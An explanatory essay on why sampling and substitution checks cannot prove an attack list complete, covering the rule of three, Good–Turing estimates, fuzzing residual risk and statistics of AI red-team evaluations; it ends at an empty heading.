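# Why Sampling-Based Checks Cannot Show That No Attack Path Was Missed

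## What do substitution and sampling checks establish, and what do they leave open?

Security testers attack a system on purpose, under controlled conditions, to learn whether a real attacker could harm it. They record which attacks work, and the system's owner then repairs the weaknesses or adds a defence against those attacks. The result is a list of known attacks, and often a defence that stops every attack on the list. Trying the listed attacks again, however often, does not show whether the list contains every attack that would work.

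The same gap exists wherever a question can have several answers. A student can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but this doesn't show whether there is a second solution. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a preprint about checking the output of large language models (AI systems that generate text), calls this gap the "completeness blind spot". As Yin acknowledges, the underlying distinction is decades old in logic and software testing.

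### The terms

A *candidate* is a proposed answer to a question that may have several answers, such as one root of an equation. In security, the candidates are *attack paths*, which are sequences of steps by which an attacker reaches a forbidden outcome. For example, an attacker might send an employee a forged invoice, capture a password, log in to the accounts server, and copy the customer database.

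Whether a sequence of steps counts as an attack path depends on the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do and which components the defender trusts. A threat model that assumes employees are honest and careful excludes the forged invoice. Böhme (2024) points out in *Guarantees in Security* that, besides the attacks a threat model includes and those it excludes, there are attacks its writers never considered. One of Böhme's examples is the image-cropping tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. People used it to cut sensitive details, such as credit card numbers, out of pictures before sharing them. In 2023 researchers found that the tool only marked the region as cropped and left the data in the file. Deleting the cropped data became a security requirement in hindsight.

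A *security gate* is a mechanism that allows or blocks an action, input or release according to a rule or test result. For example, a mail filter is a gate on inputs, and a company has a gate on releases if its rules forbid shipping a new version until it has withstood a fixed set of attacks.

A *substitution check* puts a proposed candidate into the stated condition to see whether the condition holds. Replaying a reported attack to see whether it still works is an example. A *sampling check* tests a condition at finitely many chosen or randomly drawn inputs.

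### Correctness and completeness

Let P be the condition, and let C be the list of candidates that somebody has proposed. Yin writes the two possible guarantees as follows:

- Correctness: ∀ c ∈ C : P(c). Every candidate on the list satisfies the condition.
- Completeness: ∀ x : P(x) ⇒ x ∈ C. Everything that satisfies the condition is on the list.

If S is the set of all things that satisfy P, correctness means that C is a subset of S, and completeness means that S is a subset of C. The two sets are equal only when both hold.

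Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose a building has five doors, and only the north and south doors are unlocked. If an inspector lists only the north door as unlocked, the list is correct but incomplete, and if the inspector lists all five, it is complete but incorrect. An empty list is always correct because it has no entries that could be wrong, so a tester who has found no attacks has a correct list of attacks.

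If testers run every attack in C against a gate and it blocks each one, they have established that the gate blocks everything in C. The owner wants to know that it blocks everything in S. To conclude that, the owner needs either completeness or some reason to think the gate also blocks attacks nobody listed. Such a reason may well exist. For example, a fence around a building stops people from reaching doors that the inspector overlooked. An incomplete list therefore leaves open whether the gate has a hole.

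### A worked example

For which values of a is the maximum of |x − a| + 1 on the interval from 0 to 2 equal to 3?

Suppose someone proposes a = 2, and we check it by substitution. For x between 0 and 2, the distance |x − 2| is 2 − x, so the whole expression is 3 − x, and its largest value is 3, at x = 0. The candidate passes, so the list {2} is correct. This calculation does not test a = 0, and repeating it on a second computer or to more decimal places gives the same result.

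Finding all the answers takes a different kind of argument. The expression is largest where x is farthest from a, which is at one of the ends of the interval. The interval's midpoint is 1, and the end farther from a is at a distance of 1 + |a − 1|. The maximum is therefore 2 + |a − 1| for every real number a. It equals 3 exactly when |a − 1| = 1, so the solution set is {0, 2}. The proposed list {2} is incomplete because it omits 0.

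The function is made up, but Yin reports a problem with the same pair of answers, without giving the function. The system under test proposed a = 2, the substitution check passed it, and the omitted a = 0 went unnoticed. Comparing the system's whole solution set with the true set, supplied by a symbolic solver (software that manipulates equations exactly), changed the pass to a failure. The comparison caught the omission because the solver handles all values of a at once, and anyone who uses the comparison has to trust the solver to do so correctly.

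A program that tested random real values of a between −1 and 3 would almost certainly miss the missing answer, a = 0, even after a million draws, because the probability of drawing exactly 0 is zero. Accepting near misses improves the odds, though working out how much a run of clean draws then shows takes a separate calculation. The program's user would also have to know that solutions have near misses around them. Many attacks have none. For example, a login system rejects a password with one wrong character just as it rejects a completely wrong one.

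Sampling is also weaker than substitution at checking correctness. When the list of candidates is finite, someone can substitute each one and settle whether the list is correct. When the proposed answer is a range of numbers, nobody can try them all, so a sample can refute the answer but not confirm it. Yin's system caught one wrong range, an answer of "all numbers from −1 to 1" where the correct answer was "all numbers from 0 to 1". Half of the claimed range was wrong, so a sample was likely to include a wrong value. A sample can miss a narrow gap in an otherwise correct range. Sampling a range therefore establishes neither correctness nor completeness, though it can expose wrong values inside the range, and can expose a missing solution if a value drawn from outside the range happens to satisfy the condition.

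### "Sound" and "complete" in other people's work

The research literature uses "complete" in senses that conflict with the one above, and the meaning of "sound" varies just as much. Definitions in Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness*, a set of lecture slides on program analysis, help explain why. An analysis is sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. But what counts as a claim depends on the tool. A bug finder's warning means "here is a bug", while a verifier's approval means "there are no bugs".

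| Tool | Meaning of its output | "Sound" | "Complete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug finder | This is a bug | Every reported bug is real | Every real bug gets a report |
| Verifier | This program has no bugs | Every approved program is free of bugs | Every bug-free program gets approval |

A sound verifier never approves a program that contains a bug. A bug finder is complete if it misses no bugs, which is why Smaragdakis writes in his slides that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder." Soundness and completeness switch roles when the claim changes from the presence of bugs to their absence.

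In practice, people use "sound" and "complete" even more loosely. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* reserves "sound" for tools that report all possible bugs, but warns that others use it for tools whose every finding is a real bug, which the article calls completeness. A glossary from NIST, the American standards institute, defines "sound" as "every finding is correct". Under that definition, a finding can be that a weakness is present or that it is absent, so it covers both uses. *Soundness and Completeness*, an online guide to verifying neural networks, uses "complete" in a third sense, for a method that always answers yes or no and never "unknown". The guide also calls a wrong "safe" verdict a false positive, whereas bug hunters would call it a false negative.

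From here on, completeness means that everything that satisfies the condition is on the list. Smaragdakis suggests asking, of any tool that returns results, whether these are supposed to be the only ones or whether at least these are supposed to be valid. According to the slides, the answer is often "only in the mind of its user". People who read a test report can therefore mistake a passed check on ten known attacks for an assurance about all attacks.

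### Why one attack is easy to show and "no other" is hard

A tester who finds a working attack can show that it works by handing over the steps. Anyone with a copy of the system can replay them and watch the forbidden outcome happen, without having to trust the tester or know how the tester found the attack. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate, meaning something short that a sceptic can check quickly.

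No single example can prove that there is no other attack, because that is a claim about every input the system could receive. For example, a control panel with forty on/off switches has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and one of them might open a vault. If one does, a person can write it down in forty symbols and check it in one try. Showing that none does requires ruling out every combination, unless someone who understands the wiring can find a shortcut.

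In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, a yes/no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check. "Does any combination open the vault?" is in NP. A question belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Does every combination leave the vault shut?" is in coNP, because a single combination that opens it proves the "no". It is harder to say what would certify a "yes" to that question. Nobody knows whether all questions in coNP have short certificates for their "yes" answers, and most complexity theorists expect that some do not.

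This concerns guarantees across all such questions and does not rule out proving a particular completeness claim. The argument about |x − a| + 1 excludes every real number except 0 and 2 in a few lines, and those lines are a certificate. A working attack is its own certificate, whereas someone has to discover a proof that there is no other attack. The problem is harder for programs whose inputs and running time have no limit. Böhme cites Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, by which no procedure can correctly decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs.

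Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, reaches a related asymmetry from the direction of experience. A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no stretch of quiet shows that it is secure, because the breach may still lie ahead. Herley mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those fifteen years do not prove the password safe. (They do not refute the people who say that such passwords will be guessed, either, as long as those people name no date.)

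Herley also separates "no bad outcome will happen" from "no bad outcome can happen". Saying that a list of attack paths is complete makes the second, stronger claim, because an attacker could use a missing path even if no one ever does. Herley argues that observation cannot establish that something is impossible. A proof can establish this, given assumptions about what attackers can do.

If no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can refute someone who insists that an extra measure is necessary for security. Herley thinks the field has accumulated password rules and other precautions in this way. It can add precautions as new information arrives, but it never removes any. The mere possibility of an unlisted attack is therefore weak support for any specific defence, because it supports every defence equally.

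### Dijkstra's remark on testing

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) contains the best-known statement of the limit, that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..."

In the notes, the line is a corollary of an argument about hardware. Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction, and whole classes of critical cases may go untested. The circuit would also perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but Dijkstra argued that every one has to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones the machine will need.

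The slogan omits a condition of the argument, which applies, in Dijkstra's words, as long as "the mechanism is regarded as a black box", that is, as long as the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. The remedy in the notes is to reason from the structure of the circuit or program. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that Dijkstra's text leaves room for another exception, a function with so few possible inputs that one can test them all. How many inputs can be tested depends on the hardware. A processor that performed a billion multiplications a second would get through Dijkstra's 18 quadrillion in about seven months. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers would take the same processor around 10^22 years.

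Software security has the same problem. Böhme observes that testing and fuzzing, in which one program runs another on many generated inputs, support only existential statements ("there is an input that does this"), while security is a universal claim ("no input does this"). One of Böhme's cases is Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. A careful manual audit found that, after years of fuzzing, Suricata still contained a one-line division-by-zero bug that an attacker could have used to knock it out of service.

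Böhme then argues that everyone should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. This goes further than the logic of testing, which shows only that tests leave open whether such flaws exist. The assumption rests on a long record of attackers breaking systems despite credible assurances. It is reasonable for large software, but would be much less reasonable for a forty-switch panel whose wiring somebody has traced.

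### Yin's levels and the mathematics study

Yin applies the old distinction to the programs and models that check a language model's answers. In ordinary program verification, a human writes the specification and a tool checks the program against it. Yin observes that a language model under test often writes at least part of the specification itself. The preprint therefore grades every checking method by where its condition comes from and what a pass guarantees.

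| Level | Where the condition comes from | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model's own declaration | Nothing | The model reports "I checked it" |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the problem text or code | A match with the rule | A check that the answer has the required form |
| L2 | Objective ground truth, such as a known-correct answer | Correctness | Substituting a root into its equation |
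| L3 | A property written into a decidable system, one where a procedure always reaches an answer | Completeness for one property | Comparing whole solution sets |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Completeness across the domain | The part of the Rust compiler that rules out a class of memory errors |
| L5 | No source could supply it | Completeness for any property whatever | None; Yin argues that it is impossible |

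The guarantees at L3 and L4 hold only inside a domain declared beforehand, such as polynomial equations of degree four or less with real coefficients. If the domain is defined afterwards as "whatever the method managed to solve", the method is complete by definition and guarantees nothing. Yin's argument against L5 is that "any property" would include program behaviour, where Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure, as well as facts about the outside world and matters of taste, for which no formal procedure exists.

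Yin's main thesis is that more test points, or better-chosen ones, can improve an L2 check but never make it an L3 check, because a gap between the points always remains. According to Yin, this follows from the definitions of substitution and sampling, and reaching L3 requires restating the problem so that a solver can treat all cases together. The claim is right for black boxes with unlimited inputs but too strong for sampling in general. A finite number of checks can settle some problems completely, either because they cover every input or because known structure determines the values between the points checked.

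The preprint also includes a small mathematics study. Yin built a system in which a language model split each problem into parts and solved them, a deterministic program checked the parts, and the system then combined the results. In three runs on 20 problems, it got 16, 15 and 13 right. The same kind of language model working alone got all 20 right each time. Yin reports this as a negative result and attributes it to the model splitting the problems incorrectly, so that the checker verified the wrong subproblems.

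Those scores are weak evidence about the blind spot in either direction, because they measure how often the whole pipeline ended in a right answer, and a baseline of 20 out of 20 left no room for any checker to help. A 20-problem run in which the system checked its final answers by sampling is more relevant. It produced three false passes, wrong answers that the checker approved. Yin attributes all three to the sample not including the missing candidate or the hole inside the claimed range. Yin does not identify which run this was or how it relates to the three scored ones. Three cases are enough to show that the failure happens outside textbooks, but they don't give a usable estimate of how often.

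The preprint's empirical evidence is limited in other ways too. The preprint has a single author and uses a single family of models. Yin wrote the 42 unit cases on which the mathematics checker scored perfectly, and nobody has validated them independently. The levels have been only partly tested. When language models applied the grading procedure without seeing Yin's answers, they agreed with each other fairly well (κ between 0.77 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but a model and Yin agreed much less (0.43 to 0.55). No independent human has tried the procedure.

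None of this affects the two formulas, which need no experiment. Yin credits formal methods with the distinction and does not claim to have discovered the formulas. The preprint offers a procedure for labelling which guarantee a given checker provides. It also extends the argument to a security gate for AI agents, where the evidence needs to be examined separately. Yin leaves to future work how often an incomplete check leads to an actual error and how much a user gains by moving from L2 to L3.

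## How much does a sample without a successful attack show?

If testers try 520 attacks on a security gate and it blocks every one, they have evidence that attacks of that kind don't succeed often, but they still cannot say that no attack would work. If one in ten such attacks got through, 520 failures in a row would be almost impossible, but if only one in a million did, that would be the expected result.

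### The rule of three

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks in a test that reach their goal. It is zero in a clean test. The gate's owner would rather know the long-run rate p, the share that would succeed if the testers kept drawing attacks from the same source forever. Suppose each attack is an independent draw that succeeds with probability p.

One attack fails with probability 1 − p, and n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a chance of exactly 5%:

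(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. Taking natural logarithms gives a simple approximation of the bound. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n.

| Attacks tried, none successful | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
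|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% (one in 174) | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.1426% (one in 701) | 0.1429% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medicine in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* When an operation has gone well every time so far, surgeons have the same problem as security testers whose sample contains no successful attack. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

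Testers need ten times as many attacks to make the bound ten times smaller, and no finite number brings it to zero. Even a success rate of exactly zero would not make the list of attacks complete, because the source may never produce some of the attacks that work.

The calculation starts from a supposed rate and gives the chance of a clean run, so the result doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. A statement like that requires a prior, which is an opinion, held before the test, about which rates are likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends building the prior from all the available information, and warns that a 95% bound chosen to be cautious can backfire when somebody uses it in a later calculation.

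For example, suppose one gate has blocked 100 attacks out of 100 and another has blocked 10,000 out of 10,000. Their bounds are about 3% and 0.03%, and these differ only because the second gate was tested more. The two gates could be identical, but an owner who treats the bounds as estimates will conclude that the first lets through a hundred times as many attacks, and may pay to replace it.

### How far should a clean result change anyone's mind?

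*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Evaluators send a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then count how many of those answers it gives. AdvBench, a widely used set of such prompts, has 520.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. On the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a model with the higher rate would give no harmful answers 59.4% of the time (0.999^520), and a model with the lower rate 77.1% of the time (0.9995^520). The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.77. After a clean result, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate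 from 50% to 44%.

If both kinds of model were ten times as harmful, at one prompt in 100 and one in 200, the worse model would pass only 0.5% of the time and the better one 7.4%, a ratio of 0.07. The same evaluator's probability that the model is the worse kind would fall from 50% to 7%. The number of prompts is the same as before, but passing is now stronger evidence, because at the lower rates of harm either model would probably have passed.

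Kaur uses "false certification" to mean the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes cleanly. The table shows this chance for 520 prompts and the number of prompts needed to reduce it to 5%. The last column shows the number of prompts needed for a clean result to halve the odds that the model has the stated harm rate rather than half that rate.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean pass on 520 prompts | Prompts that cut this chance to 5% | Prompts that halve the odds |
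|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 |

The third column applies the rule of three in reverse, for example dividing 3 by 0.01 to get 300. "False certification" is the share of bad models that pass. The share of passing models that are bad is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many models were bad to begin with.

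Kaur concludes that the public test sets are already large enough for a clean result to be informative about harms that occur at a rate of around one in 100, but that no affordable test set is large enough for rare harms. A clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, so evaluators need another kind of evidence for harms that rare. It is unknown whether any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that it is.

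Showing that a new model has a lower harm rate than an old one takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, evaluators need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, they would detect it only 22.6% of the time.

### Can a clean sheet outweigh a failure?

Kaur finds that a sample with no failures can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, if harm is common enough. In a test of 520 prompts that compares a given rate of harm with half that rate, the two results are equally strong evidence when the given rate is about 0.13%. The sample with no failures is stronger only above that rate.

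"Outweigh" is a misleading word for part of that range, because a single harmful answer can favour the same model as none. In the earlier comparison between 1% and 0.5%, the worse model should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three. An evaluator who sees exactly one has seen fewer than either model would usually give, and should therefore lean towards the better model. That result favours the better model by a factor of 7, while a sample with no harmful answers favours it by a factor of 14.

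A sample with no failures and a sample with one failure favour different models only when the rate is below about 0.27%. At 0.2%, a sample with no failures favours the better model by a factor of 1.7, and a sample with one failure favours the worse model by a factor of 1.2. Between about 0.13% and 0.27%, the sample with no failures is the stronger evidence of the two, though both are weak.

These comparisons concern rates. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain harmful answer, but if the harm is rare, a sample without a successful attack is weak evidence that it can't. Kaur treats whether a model can produce the answer as a separate question from how often it does, and whether a list of attack paths is complete depends on the first question. A success rate of one in 520 can be enough for an attacker who needs to get in only once.

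### Better attacks and more attacks

A test that better distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones can provide strong evidence without a large sample. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one ninth. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator would need roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response to reach the same ratio, if unsafe systems cause harm once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones once in 2,000.

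The strength of this evidence depends on the gap between the two percentages. If the team would break 90% of unsafe systems and also 85% of safe ones, its failure is weak evidence of safety, and five separate failures are slightly weaker evidence than the single failure above. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test is informative. These percentages are illustrations, and Kaur has not measured them for any real team. To measure the first one, evaluators would have to have the team attack a system they know is unsafe.

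Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and writes that the mathematics is elementary and not claimed as novel. Anyone can check the formulas with a calculator, so the affiliation matters little for them. The harm rates are weaker, because Kaur assumes them from sparse published estimates. The largest test set in the comparison is a 2,100-question multiple-choice quiz about safety. It can't be used to attack a model, so "no harm in 2,100" is only a worked example of the formula.

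### Ten versions of one attack

The formulas so far assume independent trials, but testers often write a few dozen attack templates and make several variants of each. If a gate blocks one variant, it will probably block the others, so the later variants add less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let m be the number of variants per template, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same template. If ρ is 0 the outcomes are unrelated, and if ρ is 1 all variants of a template succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is then

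n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 attacks then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 1.1% instead of 0.57%. With a correlation of 1, the 520 attacks count as only 52, and the bound rises to nearly 6%. Kaur cautions that putting the effective size into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. Positive correlation makes a run with no successful attacks more likely at any given success rate, so such a run is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

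Published results rarely include the information a reader would need to make this correction. Kaur's example is AI company Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found that the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of them, a rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't say how many of those answers were bad. Users would care about the rate per answer, which nobody can calculate from the published figures. About half the sampled answers to one of the four prompts were bad, so the bad answers were clustered.

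This problem is worse with human attackers. If an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the reply to the last, the probes are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and without the notes from the first.

### What the finds say about what was not found

Most tests of large systems reveal some flaws, and how often the same ones recur gives some indication of how many remain. If testers keep finding the same few flaws, they have probably found most of those their method can reach, but if nearly every flaw they find is new, there are probably many more.

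The *missing mass* is the probability that the next draw from the sampled source will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to the wartime effort to break the German Enigma cipher.

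Suppose testers have collected 200 reports of flaws, and 12 kinds of flaw appear in exactly one report each. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6% of further reports should describe a new kind. This is because exactly 12 of the 200 reports describe a kind of flaw that would be new to someone who had read only the other 199, and the next report is in much the same position relative to the 200 as each of them is to the other 199.

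Suppose each draw produces kind i with probability p_i. After n draws, the expected missing mass is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all kinds. The estimate, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by n, has an expected value equal to the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Its exponent is smaller by one, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. This argument assumes that the draws are independent and the source does not change, but it works even if the number of kinds is unknown.

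The estimate depends on how testers record the results. If they write down only "blocked" or "not blocked", 520 blocked attacks count as 520 sightings of the same kind. No kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, and the rule of three is the better guide. Deleting duplicates causes the opposite error. If the list has one entry per flaw, every flaw appears exactly once, so the estimate is 100% however thorough the testing was.

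### An upper bound on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the Good–Turing estimate to software before release. They treat each encounter between a test user and a bug as a draw. The share of encounters that involve a bug seen only once then estimates how likely a user is to meet a bug that nobody has seen. They describe the estimate as a conservative upper bound that never understates the risk.

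Their own simulation contradicts the word "never". They invented a program with 20 equally common bugs, so they knew the true missing mass, and they compared it with the estimate across many random samples of encounters.

| Encounters in the sample | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
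| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The average estimate is above the average true value in every row, as the formula predicts. But a developer has only one sample, and with 50 encounters, the estimate was too low in 43% of samples. A 95% upper bound would be too low in at most 5%.

The 89% in the last row is less reassuring than it looks. After 100 encounters, about 89% of samples contained all 20 bugs, so their true missing mass was zero and the estimate could not be too low. The other samples lacked at least one bug, and each bug accounts for 5% of encounters, so their true missing mass was at least 5%. The estimate would need five bugs seen exactly once to reach 5%, but the average sample had fewer than one such bug. So when a bug was still missing, the estimate was almost always too low.

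Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate noisy and mention that mathematicians have derived margins a developer could add to it. With such a margin, the estimate could serve as an upper bound in an individual case. They also acknowledge that public bug trackers are unsuitable as data, since most users who hit a bug don't report it and most bugs get one report no matter how many people hit them.

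They also claim that the estimate automatically covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, which is important for security. If a crash at the sign-in screen stops 30% of users, none of those users can reach a bug on the next screen. They argue that the hidden bug can affect at most the 30% who reach the crash. This is true, but if many testers reported the crash, it doesn't count as a bug seen once, and the estimate may be close to zero. When developers fix the crash, the 30% are exposed to any bugs on the next screen. The estimate applies to the software as it was during the test, which developers usually change in response to the results.

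### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

The same estimate had already reached software testing by another route. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest. The ecologist wants to know how many species are still uncaught, just as a program's owner wants to know what the fuzzer has not yet made the program do.

A fuzzer that has found no crashes can still estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. Böhme does this by counting paths, the different routes that inputs take through the program's code. Two inputs belong to the same species if they take the same path and have the same outcome. The first input to cause a crash therefore always belongs to a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a first crash can't be higher than the chance that it belongs to a new species. The chance of a new species is called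 the missing mass, and the fuzzer can estimate it while it runs.

Böhme's example is libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to display images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. Exactly one input had taken each of 447 paths, so the estimated rate of discovery was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or one new path in every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths remained, which lowered the estimate to one in 1.3 million. At the fuzzer's speed, the expected wait for a new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

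Without the estimate, a tester would probably have looked at the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, and drawn the opposite conclusion. This measure depends on a single event, and in Böhme's data it jumped by factors of up to 10,000 within seconds.

An estimate of one in 1.3 million means that the next input has at most that chance of showing anything new. It does not measure the chance that the program has a bug. If one input in ten billion crashes the program, the bug is certainly there, and the estimate can still be accurate. Böhme therefore claims too much in arguing, as an answer to Dijkstra, that testing can show bugs to be absent "with a certain likelihood". The estimate also covers only inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files, as Böhme says in a footnote, and an attacker's inputs may come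 from elsewhere.

### When the estimate is too high or too low

Later work found that some estimates were much too high, which wastes testing time, and others were much too low, which gives false confidence. These errors have different causes and matter to different people.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, study the estimates that are too high. Fuzzers often count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and a single input can run through many blocks. In the paper's illustration, the first input visits 23 blocks. Each block has appeared once in one draw, so the estimate is 23, which cannot be a probability. After 99 inputs, the estimate has settled at 0.04. The hundredth input enters a rarely used part of the program and visits about a thousand new blocks, and the estimate jumps to 10.

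Lee and Böhme instead count inputs, not blocks: they count the inputs that visited at least one block that no other input visited. In the illustration this is 3 out of 100, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the new method's typical error was a fifth of the old one's. On four programs with known bugs, they also compared both estimates with the observed chance of finding a bug. The old estimate was too high by a factor of roughly 125 to 3,600, and the new one by roughly 40 to 350. Even the new estimate is a very loose bound on the risk of a bug, mainly because most new code that a fuzzer reaches contains no bug.

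Fuzzers that learn during a run can produce risk estimates that are too low. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to make further inputs. Each saved input can bring code that was almost unreachable within closer reach, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the run. The Good–Turing method relies on this chance staying the same. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates for such fuzzers are systematically and substantially too low. A tester who trusts them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the intended level. The fuzzer in the libjpeg-turbo example learns in this way, so its estimates may also be too low.

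Böhme and colleagues proposed corrected estimation methods for fuzzers that learn, and Lee and Böhme later tested them. One method counts only recent inputs, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Another keeps separate counts for each starting input, and its estimates were too high by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. A figure such as "one in a million" from these methods could therefore be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

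### How many kinds are missing?

The missing mass does not determine how many attacks remain. A single undiscovered attack might account for 1% of future draws, or a thousand undiscovered attacks might together account for a millionth. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates three quantities that people tend to confuse: the chance that the next draw is a new kind, the number of new kinds in a further batch of draws, and the total number of kinds. A claim of completeness concerns the total, which is the hardest to estimate because it includes kinds too rare to appear in the sample.

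Böhme's fuzzing run shows the difficulty. Böhme estimated the total number of paths with a formula from ecology, which squares the number of paths seen once, divides by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the number already found. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The formula adds 1,427, for a total of about 6,400. After 24 hours the fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths, with 95 seen once and 42 seen twice. The formula then adds 107, for a total of about 5,200. Böhme's display put the run at 98% of the paths the fuzzer could reach and showed a suggestion to stop.

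By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, almost 200 more than the earlier estimate of the total. The new estimate was 5,408. An error of 4% is small in ecology, but here it meant that at least 300 paths had been missing rather than the estimated 100 or so, and any of them could have contained a vulnerability.

Another method, capture–recapture, compares what two teams find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention this method, which software engineers borrowed from ecologists and apply to inspectors who work independently. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 flaws, or two thirds. If the second team's 15 are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the first team found about two thirds of all the flaws too. Its 20 flaws are two thirds of 30, so about 30 exist. Together the teams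 found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about 5 are still missing.

With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a good deal. If the teams had shared 9 flaws instead of 10, the estimate would be 7 missing flaws, and if they had shared 11, it would be 3.

The larger problem is that two teams tend to find the same flaws, because some flaws are easy to find and teams often have the same tools and training. The extra overlap lowers the estimate. Suppose the system has 50 flaws, 20 easy and 30 hard. The first team finds 16 easy flaws and 4 hard ones, and the second finds 12 easy and 3 hard. If neither team influences the other, they should share about 9.6 easy flaws and 0.4 hard ones. The totals are then 20 and 15, with 10 in common, as before. The formula estimates that 5 flaws were missed when the true number is 25, and the owner can't detect the error from these totals.

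Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error. If one team examines the login page and the other the database, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high. If the system contains a type of flaw that neither team knows how to look for, the estimate leaves it out, because it adds nothing to any of the three totals.

### The Suricata bug

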